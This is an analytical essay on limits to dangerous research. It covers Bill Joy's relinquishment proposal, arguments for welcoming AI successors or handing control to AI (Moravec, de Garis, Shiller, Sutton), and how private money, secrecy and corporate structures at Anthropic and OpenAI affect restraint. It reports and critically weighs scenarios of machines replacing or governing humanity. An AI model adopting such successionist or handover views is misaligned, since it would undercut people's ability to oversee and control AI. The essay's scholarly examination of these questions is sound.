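In April 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed giving up far more than any of these scientists had. In his *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, he warned that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics might copy themselves, so that one accident or one terrorist could do almost unlimited damage. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and that "a robot species" would be only a small step beyond it. Unlike nuclear weapons, which had needed rare materials and government laboratories, the new technologies would need mainly knowledge, and companies were developing them for profit.

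Joy considered two other responses. People could leave Earth, but most would have to stay behind. They could build defences, but he thought defences powerful enough to work would be about as dangerous as the technologies themselves. That left *relinquishment*, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which President Richard Nixon announced in 1969 without waiting for other countries. Joy attributed the decision to security rather than conscience. The weapons would take enormous effort to invent, but others could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer if nobody invented them. The same reasoning might apply to self-replicating machines. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly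 built a huge biological weapons programme.

Joy knew that checking compliance would be difficult. Inspectors would have to look inside ordinary companies, because the same research could serve useful and dangerous purposes. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He proposed new protection for trade secrets, an oath for scientists and engineers like the one doctors take, and whistleblowing even when it would seriously harm the whistleblower.

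Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these developments were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead. He thought that only a totalitarian state could enforce a broad ban, and that a ban would drive the work underground, to the least responsible people. But he accepted narrow limits, such as a rule against building machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), by the transhumanist Max More, called Joy's idea unrealistic and accused him of ignoring people who had studied the subject for years. Transhumanists hope that technology will defeat disease and ageing, so they also believe that a long delay would mean more deaths.

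John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who study how people use technology, raised a different objection the same year, that Joy had projected the technology forward and left out society. Nuclear power and genetically modified food had seemed unstoppable until the public and regulators resisted. On this view, Joy underestimated the restraints that already existed, though these work best when people can see a harm coming and have time to respond.

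The biggest weakness of Joy's proposal was its breadth. He wanted to restrict whole areas of knowledge with enormous medical and commercial value, while opponents of mirror bacteria and cloned babies could name one thing to avoid and leave useful related work alone. He was also mistaken about timing. He thought molecular machines that could build almost anything were likely within 20 years, and they have not arrived. For AI, Peter Barnett suggests a narrower restriction, which would ban the training of more powerful models and keep the existing ones. But each new model is also more useful, so the ban would immediately start to deprive people of benefits.

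Joy and Kurzweil did agree on a case for relinquishment. In October 2005, after scientists published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, the two wrote in the *New York Times* that publishing it was extremely foolish because it gave terrorists the design of a weapon. The genome is still public, but the American policy that bars federal funding for mirror life also bars funding for reconstructing the virus.

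## The view that a machine successor should be welcomed

Bill Joy assumed that his readers would not want a robot species to replace them. Some philosophers and engineers would not mind, and a few would be pleased. They think that if what matters is how well lives go, and not who lives them, people should welcome a machine successor or at least have no moral objection to one. Journalists and critics now call this view *successionism*. If it is correct, moral argument gives people a reason to build the machines.

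### Robots as descendants

Moravec bases his moral case on a comparison with parenthood. His book *Mind Children* (1988) likens intelligent robots to natural children, who go off to seek their fortunes while their aged parents fade away. Few parents regard this as a defeat. People hand down knowledge and purposes as well as genes, and Moravec thinks a robot that inherits the knowledge and purposes is a descendant in the way that matters.

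Humans also benefit in the future that Moravec (1994) describes in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*. He proposes that governments tax the robot industries and pay the money out as pensions, lowering the retirement age until it approaches birth. He calls this "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". He thinks idleness should suit people because hunter-gatherers in a good climate could live for days on an afternoon's fishing. In his account, the machines and ex-humans that have left Earth meanwhile keep redesigning themselves and eventually turn the matter around them into "fine-grained purposeful thought".

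The life Moravec describes for these machines is harsher than the family comparison suggests. An entity that falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten". He still expects decency to survive, because beings that live for ever and forget nothing would want a good reputation. But he also makes Darwinian selection the final judge, and selection favours whatever lasts, good or bad, whereas parents are usually proud of how their children turned out rather than of being outlived by them.

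### Cosmists and Terrans

In *The Artilect War* (2008), the computer scientist Hugo de Garis predicted that the politics of this century would center on whether to build "artilects", his word for machines of godlike intelligence. He called those who would build them Cosmists and those who would refuse Terrans. A third group, the Cyborgs, would try to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and the Terrans would treat them as Cosmists.

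The Cosmist case is mostly about scale. De Garis estimates that the brain processes about 10¹⁶ bits per second (10¹¹ neurons, each with 10⁴ connections that carry 10 bits per second). He estimates that an asteroid-sized computer could process 10⁵², which is 10³⁶ times as many. A human life of 80 years looks "puny" beside such a mind and in a universe billions of years old. Cosmists therefore see artilects as the next step in evolution, and building them as something close to a religion. But these estimates measure processing speed, which doesn't show that artilects should be welcomed. De Garis himself notes that supercomputers close to the brain's speed were nowhere near intelligent by human standards.

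Terrans reply that nobody could be sure how artilects would treat humans. In a 2001 draft of a book with the same title, de Garis suggests that artilects might regard humans as people regard mosquitoes. The risk is zero only if no one ever builds an artilect, and Terrans would call the Cosmists selfish for risking everybody else's lives. De Garis expects a war between the two sides to kill billions, based on extrapolating the rising death tolls of major wars since Napoleon.

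He was on both sides himself. The 2001 draft says that the possible results of his work terrified him and that he carried on out of "religious awe", which sounds much like what Oppenheimer said about technically sweet problems.

De Garis usually ended his talks by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build artilects even though they might decide to wipe it out. He reports that the vote was usually split somewhere between about 60/40 and 40/60.

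These votes are very weak evidence of what people in general think. De Garis gives no head counts, places or dates. The voters had just listened to a man who built artificial brains for a living, and the question mentions a risk without saying how large it is. The biggest problem is that the voters had chosen to attend. If only 10 per cent of the public would vote yes, but these people were nine times as likely as everyone else to attend a lecture on godlike machines, the hall would split evenly. The votes do suggest that plenty of people will publicly endorse the Cosmist position even when reminded of the danger of extinction, so the view is not confined to a few engineers.

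### The Artificial Replacement Thesis

De Garis appealed to philosophers to take up the question. The most careful argument for replacement so far is Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017), which has four premises.

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, love and the appreciation of a beautiful theorem.
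2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy. Evolution selected for survival, not for happiness, and a designer could do better.
3. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are. Shiller calls this the *Future Beneficence Principle*.
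4. The land, energy and materials that support human lives could support artificial lives more efficiently.

Shiller defends the *Artificial Replacement Thesis*, which holds that once people can design creatures with significantly better lives than humans have, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" and give its resources to those creatures.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which Shiller defends with the *non-identity problem*. Nearly any large policy changes which couples meet and when they conceive, and so changes which people are born. If one generation burns coal for its own benefit, people a century later will suffer from the warming, but most of them would not have existed otherwise. If their lives are worth living, the coal has not made those people worse off. Yet hardly anyone concludes that burning it was fine, so the duty to the future must concern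 how well future lives go, whoever lives them.

Shiller then argues that a duty not to choose the worse future must also be a duty to choose the better one, since the two are equivalent if no particular people are there to be harmed or helped. A rule that counted only harms would also forbid almost every policy, because most policies eventually do some damage. Shiller sees no moral significance in being made of silicon, so the argument extends easily from future humans to artificial creatures.

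Shiller's conclusion is milder than it sounds, because it excludes force and suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final one would have its artificial progeny for company. People might keep the right to have natural children. Shiller calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but does not claim that it is a duty.

The paper answers three objections:

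- Imperfection may make lives deeper. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial creatures whichever imperfections help, and that it would be an astonishing coincidence if humans already had the right amount of misery.
- Medicine might perfect humans instead. Shiller thinks it will be easier to design new minds than to repair old ones, and even perfect humans would still need farmland.
- Humans add to the world's diversity. Artificial creatures could be far more varied, Shiller answers, and a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

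That last concession weakens the argument more than it seems to. The fourth premise assumes that humans and machines compete for the same planet, but Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If the machines can live in space, as Moravec expects, they could have almost all the sunlight and leave Earth to the humans with very little loss of total well-being. The argument would then favour creating happy machines but not human extinction.

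Shiller accepts that some readers will find the conclusion so unwelcome that they reject a premise, and names three ways to do so. They can deny that anyone could create artificial minds, or could know they had succeeded. They can identify something irreplaceable in humans. Or they can hold that people owe future generations very little, which few philosophers believe.

### Recent defenders

The best-known living defender of succession is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work on how machines learn from trial and error. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He said that no government or organisation can impose a single view on humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, that they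 won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

The first step is too weak to support Sutton's argument, because governments with very different views of the world can still forbid the same thing, as dozens have done with human cloning. The last step is a claim about dominance, the fourth link in the chain, and Sutton mostly asserts it rather than arguing for it.

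Sutton's argument that succession would be good is separate from the four steps. He takes "the point of view of the universe", which has gone from dust to stars, to planets and then to life, and is now producing things that minds have designed. In his view, people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. He told the magazine Jacobin, for *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), that the light of human understanding "can go on without meat humans". When the writer David A. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe people out, Sutton began, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA," according to an extract that Slashdot published as *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. He also thinks it would be wrong to treat powerful AIs as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*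 Moravec had few qualms about treating machines as slaves, provided that designers made them enjoy it.

Patel objected that kinship with a successor is very little reason to welcome it. He said that Nazis were human too, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand over power. Sutton answered that most people already have no say over nuclear weapons or governments, and that he is open to change because the world is now "pretty bad". Patel replied that a Russian who was sick of the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of change would follow.

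Other defenders are less academic. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, ran an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor". Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) recounts that when the former congressman Brad Carson told the audience that AI should remain a tool, Faggella said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed. Ginevra Davis suggests in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* that creating a successor may be what humans are for. In 2014 Elon Musk said he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (a boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main program). In October 2026 he described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a success for such a boot loader. His remark does not say that humans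 should disappear, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he remains worried about AI safety.

The label "successionist" also leaves out some people who want posthumans to take over. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many technologists who want this intend to become posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. In de Garis's terms, they are Cyborgs. Lavazza and Vilaça take a milder view, imagining silicon successors with human-like dispositions only for a future in which Earth can no longer support human life.

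People often confuse succession with *handover*, in which humans would survive but a benevolent AI would decide where their civilisation went. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found few people in San Francisco who welcomed extinction and many who regarded handover as one of the better outcomes. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees shared this view and traced it to their chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called the suggestion absurd and said that letting an AI finish a task is quite different from letting it govern.

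*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the view spreads because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and recasting replacement as heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. This may well be true, but a comforting belief can still be correct, so Shiller's premises need a separate answer.

### Would the successors feel anything?

If the machines have no experiences, succession would be a disaster by Shiller's own standard, since nobody would be left to enjoy anything. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that a machine without a metabolism could at best be a "hollow" mimic that behaves like a conscious being but feels nothing.

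Shiller replies that artificial parts are taking over the functions of neurons with growing success. If a machine acts as people do because of similar processes inside it, we should think it has similar experiences, as we already do with animals. But Shiller leaves the matter open and calls it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know.

Doubt alone does not defeat the thesis. Say there is an even chance that the machines have experiences, and that if they do, they will produce ten times as much well-being per year as humans. If humans produce one unit a year, then over 10,000 years keeping them yields 10,000 units, while replacing them now yields 50,000 on average. But suppose people wait a century, find out the truth, and replace themselves only if the machines are conscious. The average is then

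100 + 9,900 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) = 54,550.

On these made-up figures, even a convinced successionist should wait. Waiting has no advantage, however, if no research can settle the question. The calculation then favours replacement, though a cautious person will reasonably object to staking the whole future on a coin toss.

### People who already exist

Another reply accepts that the machines would be happy but denies that this is enough reason to welcome them. *Eigenism* (2026) notes that if digital minds are cheaper to run and easier to please, utilitarianism seems to recommend that "we should repeal and replace ourselves entirely". It responds that well-being has moral weight only when it is connected to lives and communities that already exist, so a vast population of contented strangers would not make up for losing the people we have.

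To Shiller, this looks like the bias people show towards their own race or sex. The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006) he imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humans, and suggested that the question left for a human being is which side to be on. Such loyalty need not involve false beliefs about outsiders, whereas racism usually does. Successionists can still ask how much loyalty justifies, since a parent may favour a child, but that does not justify everything the parent might do for the child's sake.

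The objection is strongest against anyone who would accept a violent end, because a better successor does nothing for the people it kills. Shiller's gradual version kills nobody, but it may still fail the test that the sacrifice be small. People write books, plant forests and keep up traditions partly for those who will come after them, and the last human generations would lose much of their reason to do so. Whether they would do these things for artificial descendants depends on whether they would come to see them as family.

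### Nobody has agreed to this

In *Are Humans Obsolete?* (2002), the political theorist Langdon Winner criticised writers who present a posthuman future as though it were settled and the public had no say. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, told Jacobin that people with views like Sutton's were "playing dice with humanity's future" and that this should be a crime. Teslo also criticises handover, asking what role the consent of most of humanity is supposed to play.

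Shiller and Sutton both answer that the change should be voluntary. Sutton adds that people should not feel entitled to the future just because they were here first.

A voluntary replacement would probably never be complete. Suppose that 99 per cent of people chose artificial children, while the other 1 per cent had three natural children per couple and raised them to do the same. That 1 per cent, about 80 million people, would grow by half in each generation. Within 12 generations, or about 350 years, there would be eight billion humans again. So anyone who predicts that humans will disappear altogether is predicting either that almost everyone will agree to it and go on agreeing, or that some people will be compelled, which Shiller's argument does not support. Sutton also faces the difficulty that an inevitable succession is not voluntary for the people who refuse it.

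### What the disagreement means for restraint

A moral argument that divides thoughtful people does little to restrain those who want to build the technology. Someone at an AI company who feels uneasy about replacing humanity can find support for it in a peer-reviewed paper and from a Turing Award winner. This matters more in AI than in most fields because so few people can build the leading systems. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi summarised, the writer Jasmine Sun finds it hard to see how safety policy can advance while prominent people disagree about whether humans should stay in control at all.

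Passing a legal limit requires much less agreement than persuading the builders to change their minds. Connor Williams (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that handover has real support among AI insiders but is extremely unpopular with the public. Outright replacement is unlikely to poll better. Voters could support a limit without sharing a theory of value, as the members of President Clinton's bioethics commission did when they opposed cloning a child. A delay could attract Terrans who fear extinction, people who doubt that machines feel anything, and even followers of Shiller who want to know whether machines feel before they step aside. De Garis thought the rise of the artilects looked unstoppable, but in 2001 he allowed that a mass political movement against them could be the one exception. Such a movement would have to outvote the Cosmists,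 which it could do without converting them.

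## How private money and secrecy change the pace and the available limits

Officials who want to restrain research often begin with public money, because they can attach conditions to it without a new law, as President Clinton did over human cloning. Such conditions hardly work on AI, because private companies pay for nearly all the leading research and keep much of it secret. Private money and secrecy usually help people who want to go faster, but they can also slow a technology down.

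### How private funding weakens public limits

A condition on a grant binds only those who take the grant. The American guidelines on recombinant DNA were compulsory for institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health, while companies such as Genentech followed them voluntarily. Geron, a small Californian company, later paid for stem cell research that federal money could not support. The moral arguments applied equally to the private work, but a legislature would have had to pass a law to restrict it, which takes longer than adding a condition to a grant and gives companies time to lobby.

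Investors also want their money back soon. If an investor requires a return of 20 per cent a year, a profit that arrives two years late is worth 1/1.2², or about 69 per cent, of the same profit on time. A two-year pause for safety would therefore cost this investor nearly a third of the investment's value, even if no rival took advantage of the pause.

A high share price adds to the pressure. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, gives Anthropic an expected value of $1.5 trillion, about 22 times its annualized revenue for the latest quarter. If the market eventually valued Anthropic at five times its revenue, as it might a mature software company, revenue would have to reach $300 billion a year, more than four times the present rate, before people who bought at that price broke even.

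A company with patient investors still has competitors, and each company can truthfully cite the others as its reason for hurrying. Lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Meanwhile, Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for its own AI expansion, KSL reported. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's filing for its stock-market launch, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

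Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to object in time. Most academic scientists publish their methods, so critics can look for dangers in them. Scientists could warn against mirror life because the chemistry and immunology were public. Critics can examine much less of *proprietary research*, which is research whose results, methods or materials a company or other private body owns and controls. Anthropic, for example, redacted evidence from METR's assessment. Peter Barnett warns that without rules on disclosure, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

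The earlier model of the Collingridge dilemma, in which the chance of understanding a technology's harm in time to stop it peaked at 25 per cent, gives a rough idea of the cost. If secrecy delays the start of the learning by five years, and it then goes on at the same pace, the chance in year *t* is

((*t* − 5)/20) × (1 − *t*/20).

The best chance is now only about 14 per cent, halfway through year 12.

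Private money also reaches people who might otherwise be critics. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that universities short of funds set up AI centres with industry support, and that young researchers follow the money and prestige. He thinks that when technology executives say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". Companies say that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, investors fund it because it seems near, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms.

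O'Sullivan's claim that the forecasts are mainly a bid for power is much less convincing. Forecasters did promise human-level AI "in a couple of decades" for half a century, but models can now finish a week's worth of programming, which is real progress rather than marketing. The argument about money still holds, and the progress may even support it, since investors who believed the forecasts paid for much of the hardware that made those forecasts look right.

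### What the companies spend and owe

Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in American AI companies at about $109 billion in 2024, when the federal government was spending roughly $3 billion a year on AI research outside defence. The figures are not strictly comparable, because private investment also pays for sales staff and for serving customers, and the federal figure excludes military research. But the gap is about 35 to 1, so no plausible correction would make the government the main funder, and conditions on federal AI grants would not cover most of the work.

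Anthropic's accounts give a more recent picture of a single company. The figures below come from Nolan.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

A year earlier, quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion. The expenses for the third quarter alone were almost twice the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation in the mid-2020s, about $9 billion, which supports university research in most sciences outside medicine. (Anthropic's expenses include the cost of running its models for customers as well as research.)

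The losses look worse than they are. Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. The expenses also included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because the company's convertible notes rose in value, which accounting rules treat as a cost. Anthropic was not about to run out of money, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

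The more important number for restraint is the roughly $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Long contracts make commercial sense because they are cheaper, but they also make it more expensive to stop.

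Suppose a company has revenue of $100 billion a year and costs of $90 billion. It stops training new models, rivals overtake it, and its revenue halves. If all its costs also halve, it still makes a profit of $5 billion a year. But if $80 billion of the costs are fixed by contract and only the other $10 billion halves, the company takes in $50 billion, pays out $85 billion and loses $35 billion a year. Its managers may agree entirely with the case for a pause, but pausing without its rivals would bankrupt the company.

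If every company stopped at the same time, customers would have no better model to switch to, so revenue might not fall, but it would still have to grow to cover the contract payments. The $895.4 billion total would come to about $90 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years, though the actual schedule may be quite different. Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year. Some of the growth could come from selling existing models to more people, which Peter Barnett's plan would allow, and data centres built for training can often run finished models. But the contracts are based on higher demand than today's, and Barnett expects investments that depend on continued progress to make restraint politically harder.

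If Anthropic had to halt development, other companies would lose money too. Amazon and Google supply it with computing power and own shares in it. When a supplier invests in a customer, some of the money comes back as sales, an arrangement that critics call circular financing. If the customer stops buying, the supplier loses sales and its investment loses value. The Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026) warns that people who own no AI stocks would also bear the risks of a downturn. A government considering a halt would therefore have to consider jobs and retirement savings as well as safety.

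Stopping is still possible. Governments have closed profitable industries before, and they could compensate creditors or let the contracts wind down. Because the industry has large debts, a loss of investor confidence could also slow AI without a law or a moral argument, though the chips would still exist and someone could buy them cheaply. But every contract that companies sign makes a pause more expensive, which favours deciding early.

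### How secrecy, patents and size can slow a technology

Secrecy hides useful methods from rivals as well as dangers from critics. Google published the transformer in 2017, so everyone could use it. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety. How much safety had to do with it is open to doubt, but either way, a rival has to find the method itself, hire away someone who knows it, or steal it.

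Secrecy can also speed up a race, because a company that cannot see a rival's progress may assume the rival is ahead. In the late 1950s American politicians feared a "missile gap" and pressed for more missiles. By 1961 satellites had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles.

An inventor who wants a patent has to publish the method, but can then forbid others to use it, usually for 20 years. This lets a patent owner turn a moral objection into a binding rule without any legislation. When the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licensed its CRISPR patents to the seed company Monsanto in 2016, it prohibited using the technology to make *gene drives* (genetic changes that spread through a whole wild population) or seeds made sterile so that farmers have to buy new ones each year. Such a rule lasts only as long as the patent, and requires an owner who cares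 enough to impose it. It would also be hard to enforce in AI training, because a patent holder can't easily tell which method a rival is using inside its data centre.

The size of the companies matters more, because an official can find a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue but nobody could keep track of thousands of small laboratories. Big companies also have contracts, lenders and data centres that are visible from space, and they rely on the same scarce chips. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their finances, which is how people outside Anthropic know about the $895 billion.

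The American government already seems to use this. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and does not know why officials keep it quiet. If the report is right, government limits reach further into private AI research than the published rules suggest. But voters cannot judge a limit they have never heard of, and a later administration could drop it without the public noticing.

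Large companies can also lobby against a halt. Peter Barnett points out that their leaders got there partly because they believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and that they stand to gain enormously from it. Their opposition could therefore be sincere. A thousand small laboratories would be much harder to inspect, but they would have less influence over the inspectors.

### Whether a company's structure can hold it to a promise

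If investors push for speed, founders can try to build a company in which investors have little power. Anthropic has gone further in doing this than any other company of its size. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's lasting benefit. Directors are only required to balance these interests, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce that duty.

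The voting rights offer the stronger protection. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes them. Anthropic plans five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | At most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
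| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through one share | Election of a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects directors whom public shareholders can't remove. Public shareholders also can't outvote the founders on general questions, and Anthropic warns them that they will generally have no effect on any outcome "regardless of how they vote". If most founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, KSL reports, directors will serve staggered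 three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace them all at once.

The special share should work well against impatient shareholders, but less well against the founders. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which would be worth roughly $21 billion if the company reached its expected value. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of this, which would still leave about $4 billion. The founders may well resist this incentive, but the special share protects whatever they decide, including a decision to go faster.

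The trust is supposed to be a check on that. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that it chooses four of the seven directors and can stop company decisions. But a large enough majority of shareholders could act against the trustees, according to lawyers who helped design the trust, writing in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). They said the required majority would grow over time and called the trust a "modest experiment". Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. The exact terms are hard to check because the trust agreement is not public, as loops notes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026). This secrecy weakens the promise, since outsiders can't tell how easily the company could get out of it.

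The trustees' backgrounds also matter. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health charity, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The filing lists AI safety first among the expertise trustees should have, yet none of the four is known mainly for it. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds might be very good at spotting a dishonest executive but still find it hard to tell the company's researchers that a model is too dangerous to train.

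OpenAI has already tested a structure of this kind. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 they added a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, and left the nonprofit's board in control of it. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and supplied the computing power, but had no vote on the board. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

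O'Sullivan oversimplifies in concluding that the fight over Altman's dismissal from OpenAI was about profit and never about saving humanity. The directors explained themselves badly, and many employees were loyal to Altman, though they were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. But O'Sullivan is right about who held power, because the board could dismiss an executive but could not make researchers stay or supply its own data centres. Anthropic's founders and trustees would be in the same position if they ordered a halt and most of the staff objected.

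At the end of 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end its nonprofit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. Under the version the attorneys general accepted that October, the business became a public benefit corporation and removed the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the board and about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. On safety and security, directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits, which on paper is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance the two.

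OpenAI's nonprofit kept its control largely because public officials had a legal right to object. They had that right because the founders' promise had made OpenAI a charity. A moral commitment in a company's charter is most likely to last if someone outside the company can enforce it, and even then it binds only that company. If Anthropic's trustees stopped its research, OpenAI, Google and Meta would continue theirs.

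### A capability that its owners hold back

Determinists often say that once people create a capability, someone will use it. A case from December 2026 allows a partial test of this claim. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

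The companies have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They told the American government promptly and restricted access to the findings. According to VandeHei, Google also reported faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent. None of the three has broken the encryption, but they believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. So they have at least part of the capability and have chosen not to complete or use it.

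Sources disagree about what the government asked the companies to do. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report, based on anonymous sources, that the NSA asked the two companies to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause and says it is unclear whether every laboratory agreed. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes these accounts.

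In their statement, the companies announce no pause and argue that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a *replaceability argument*, the claim that abstaining is pointless because someone else will do the same thing. Withholding the findings would also be pointless if adversaries already had them, but it is consistent with continuing the research if the aim is to gain time. Research shows defenders what to replace, and secrecy delays attackers while the defenders replace it.

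The case is evidence against the strong claim that every capability gets used at once, but much weaker evidence that companies will hold back something profitable. Anthropic and OpenAI can't legally sell access to other people's messages, and their own systems depend on the same cryptography. They also tend to withhold only what would do harm. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described two earlier results openly, because neither affected any system in use. Companies hold back less when a dangerous ability has paying customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to release its Astra model broadly although the model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity. At first, the company reserved the strongest of those abilities for trusted testers.

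Outsiders also couldn't tell if someone did use the cryptographic findings. The NSA now knows about them, and its job is both to read foreign communications and to protect American ones. There is no public evidence that it has used them, but there probably wouldn't be any if it had.

The secret may not last. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work, and staff change employers. Future models that anyone can buy may also be able to find the same things, which is why both companies say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. Rivals also know from the announcement that there is something to find.

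The separate discoveries are the most worrying sign. If the two laboratories found the same weaknesses, a third could probably find them too, and if they found different ones, there may be many more. Suppose five other groups each have a 10 per cent chance a year of finding a given weakness. The chance that none of them does is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, over one year and about 21 per cent over three. An older secret of this kind lasted 16 years, but only people could have rediscovered it then. In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, and after talks with the NSA they kept it to themselves. Two academics in Israel published the same idea in 1990.

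This secret doesn't have to be kept for ever, because it loses most of its value once people stop using the old cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Banks, hospitals and governments with old equipment will probably take longer. Even a complete switch would not protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored, because anyone who later learns to break the old codes could read them.

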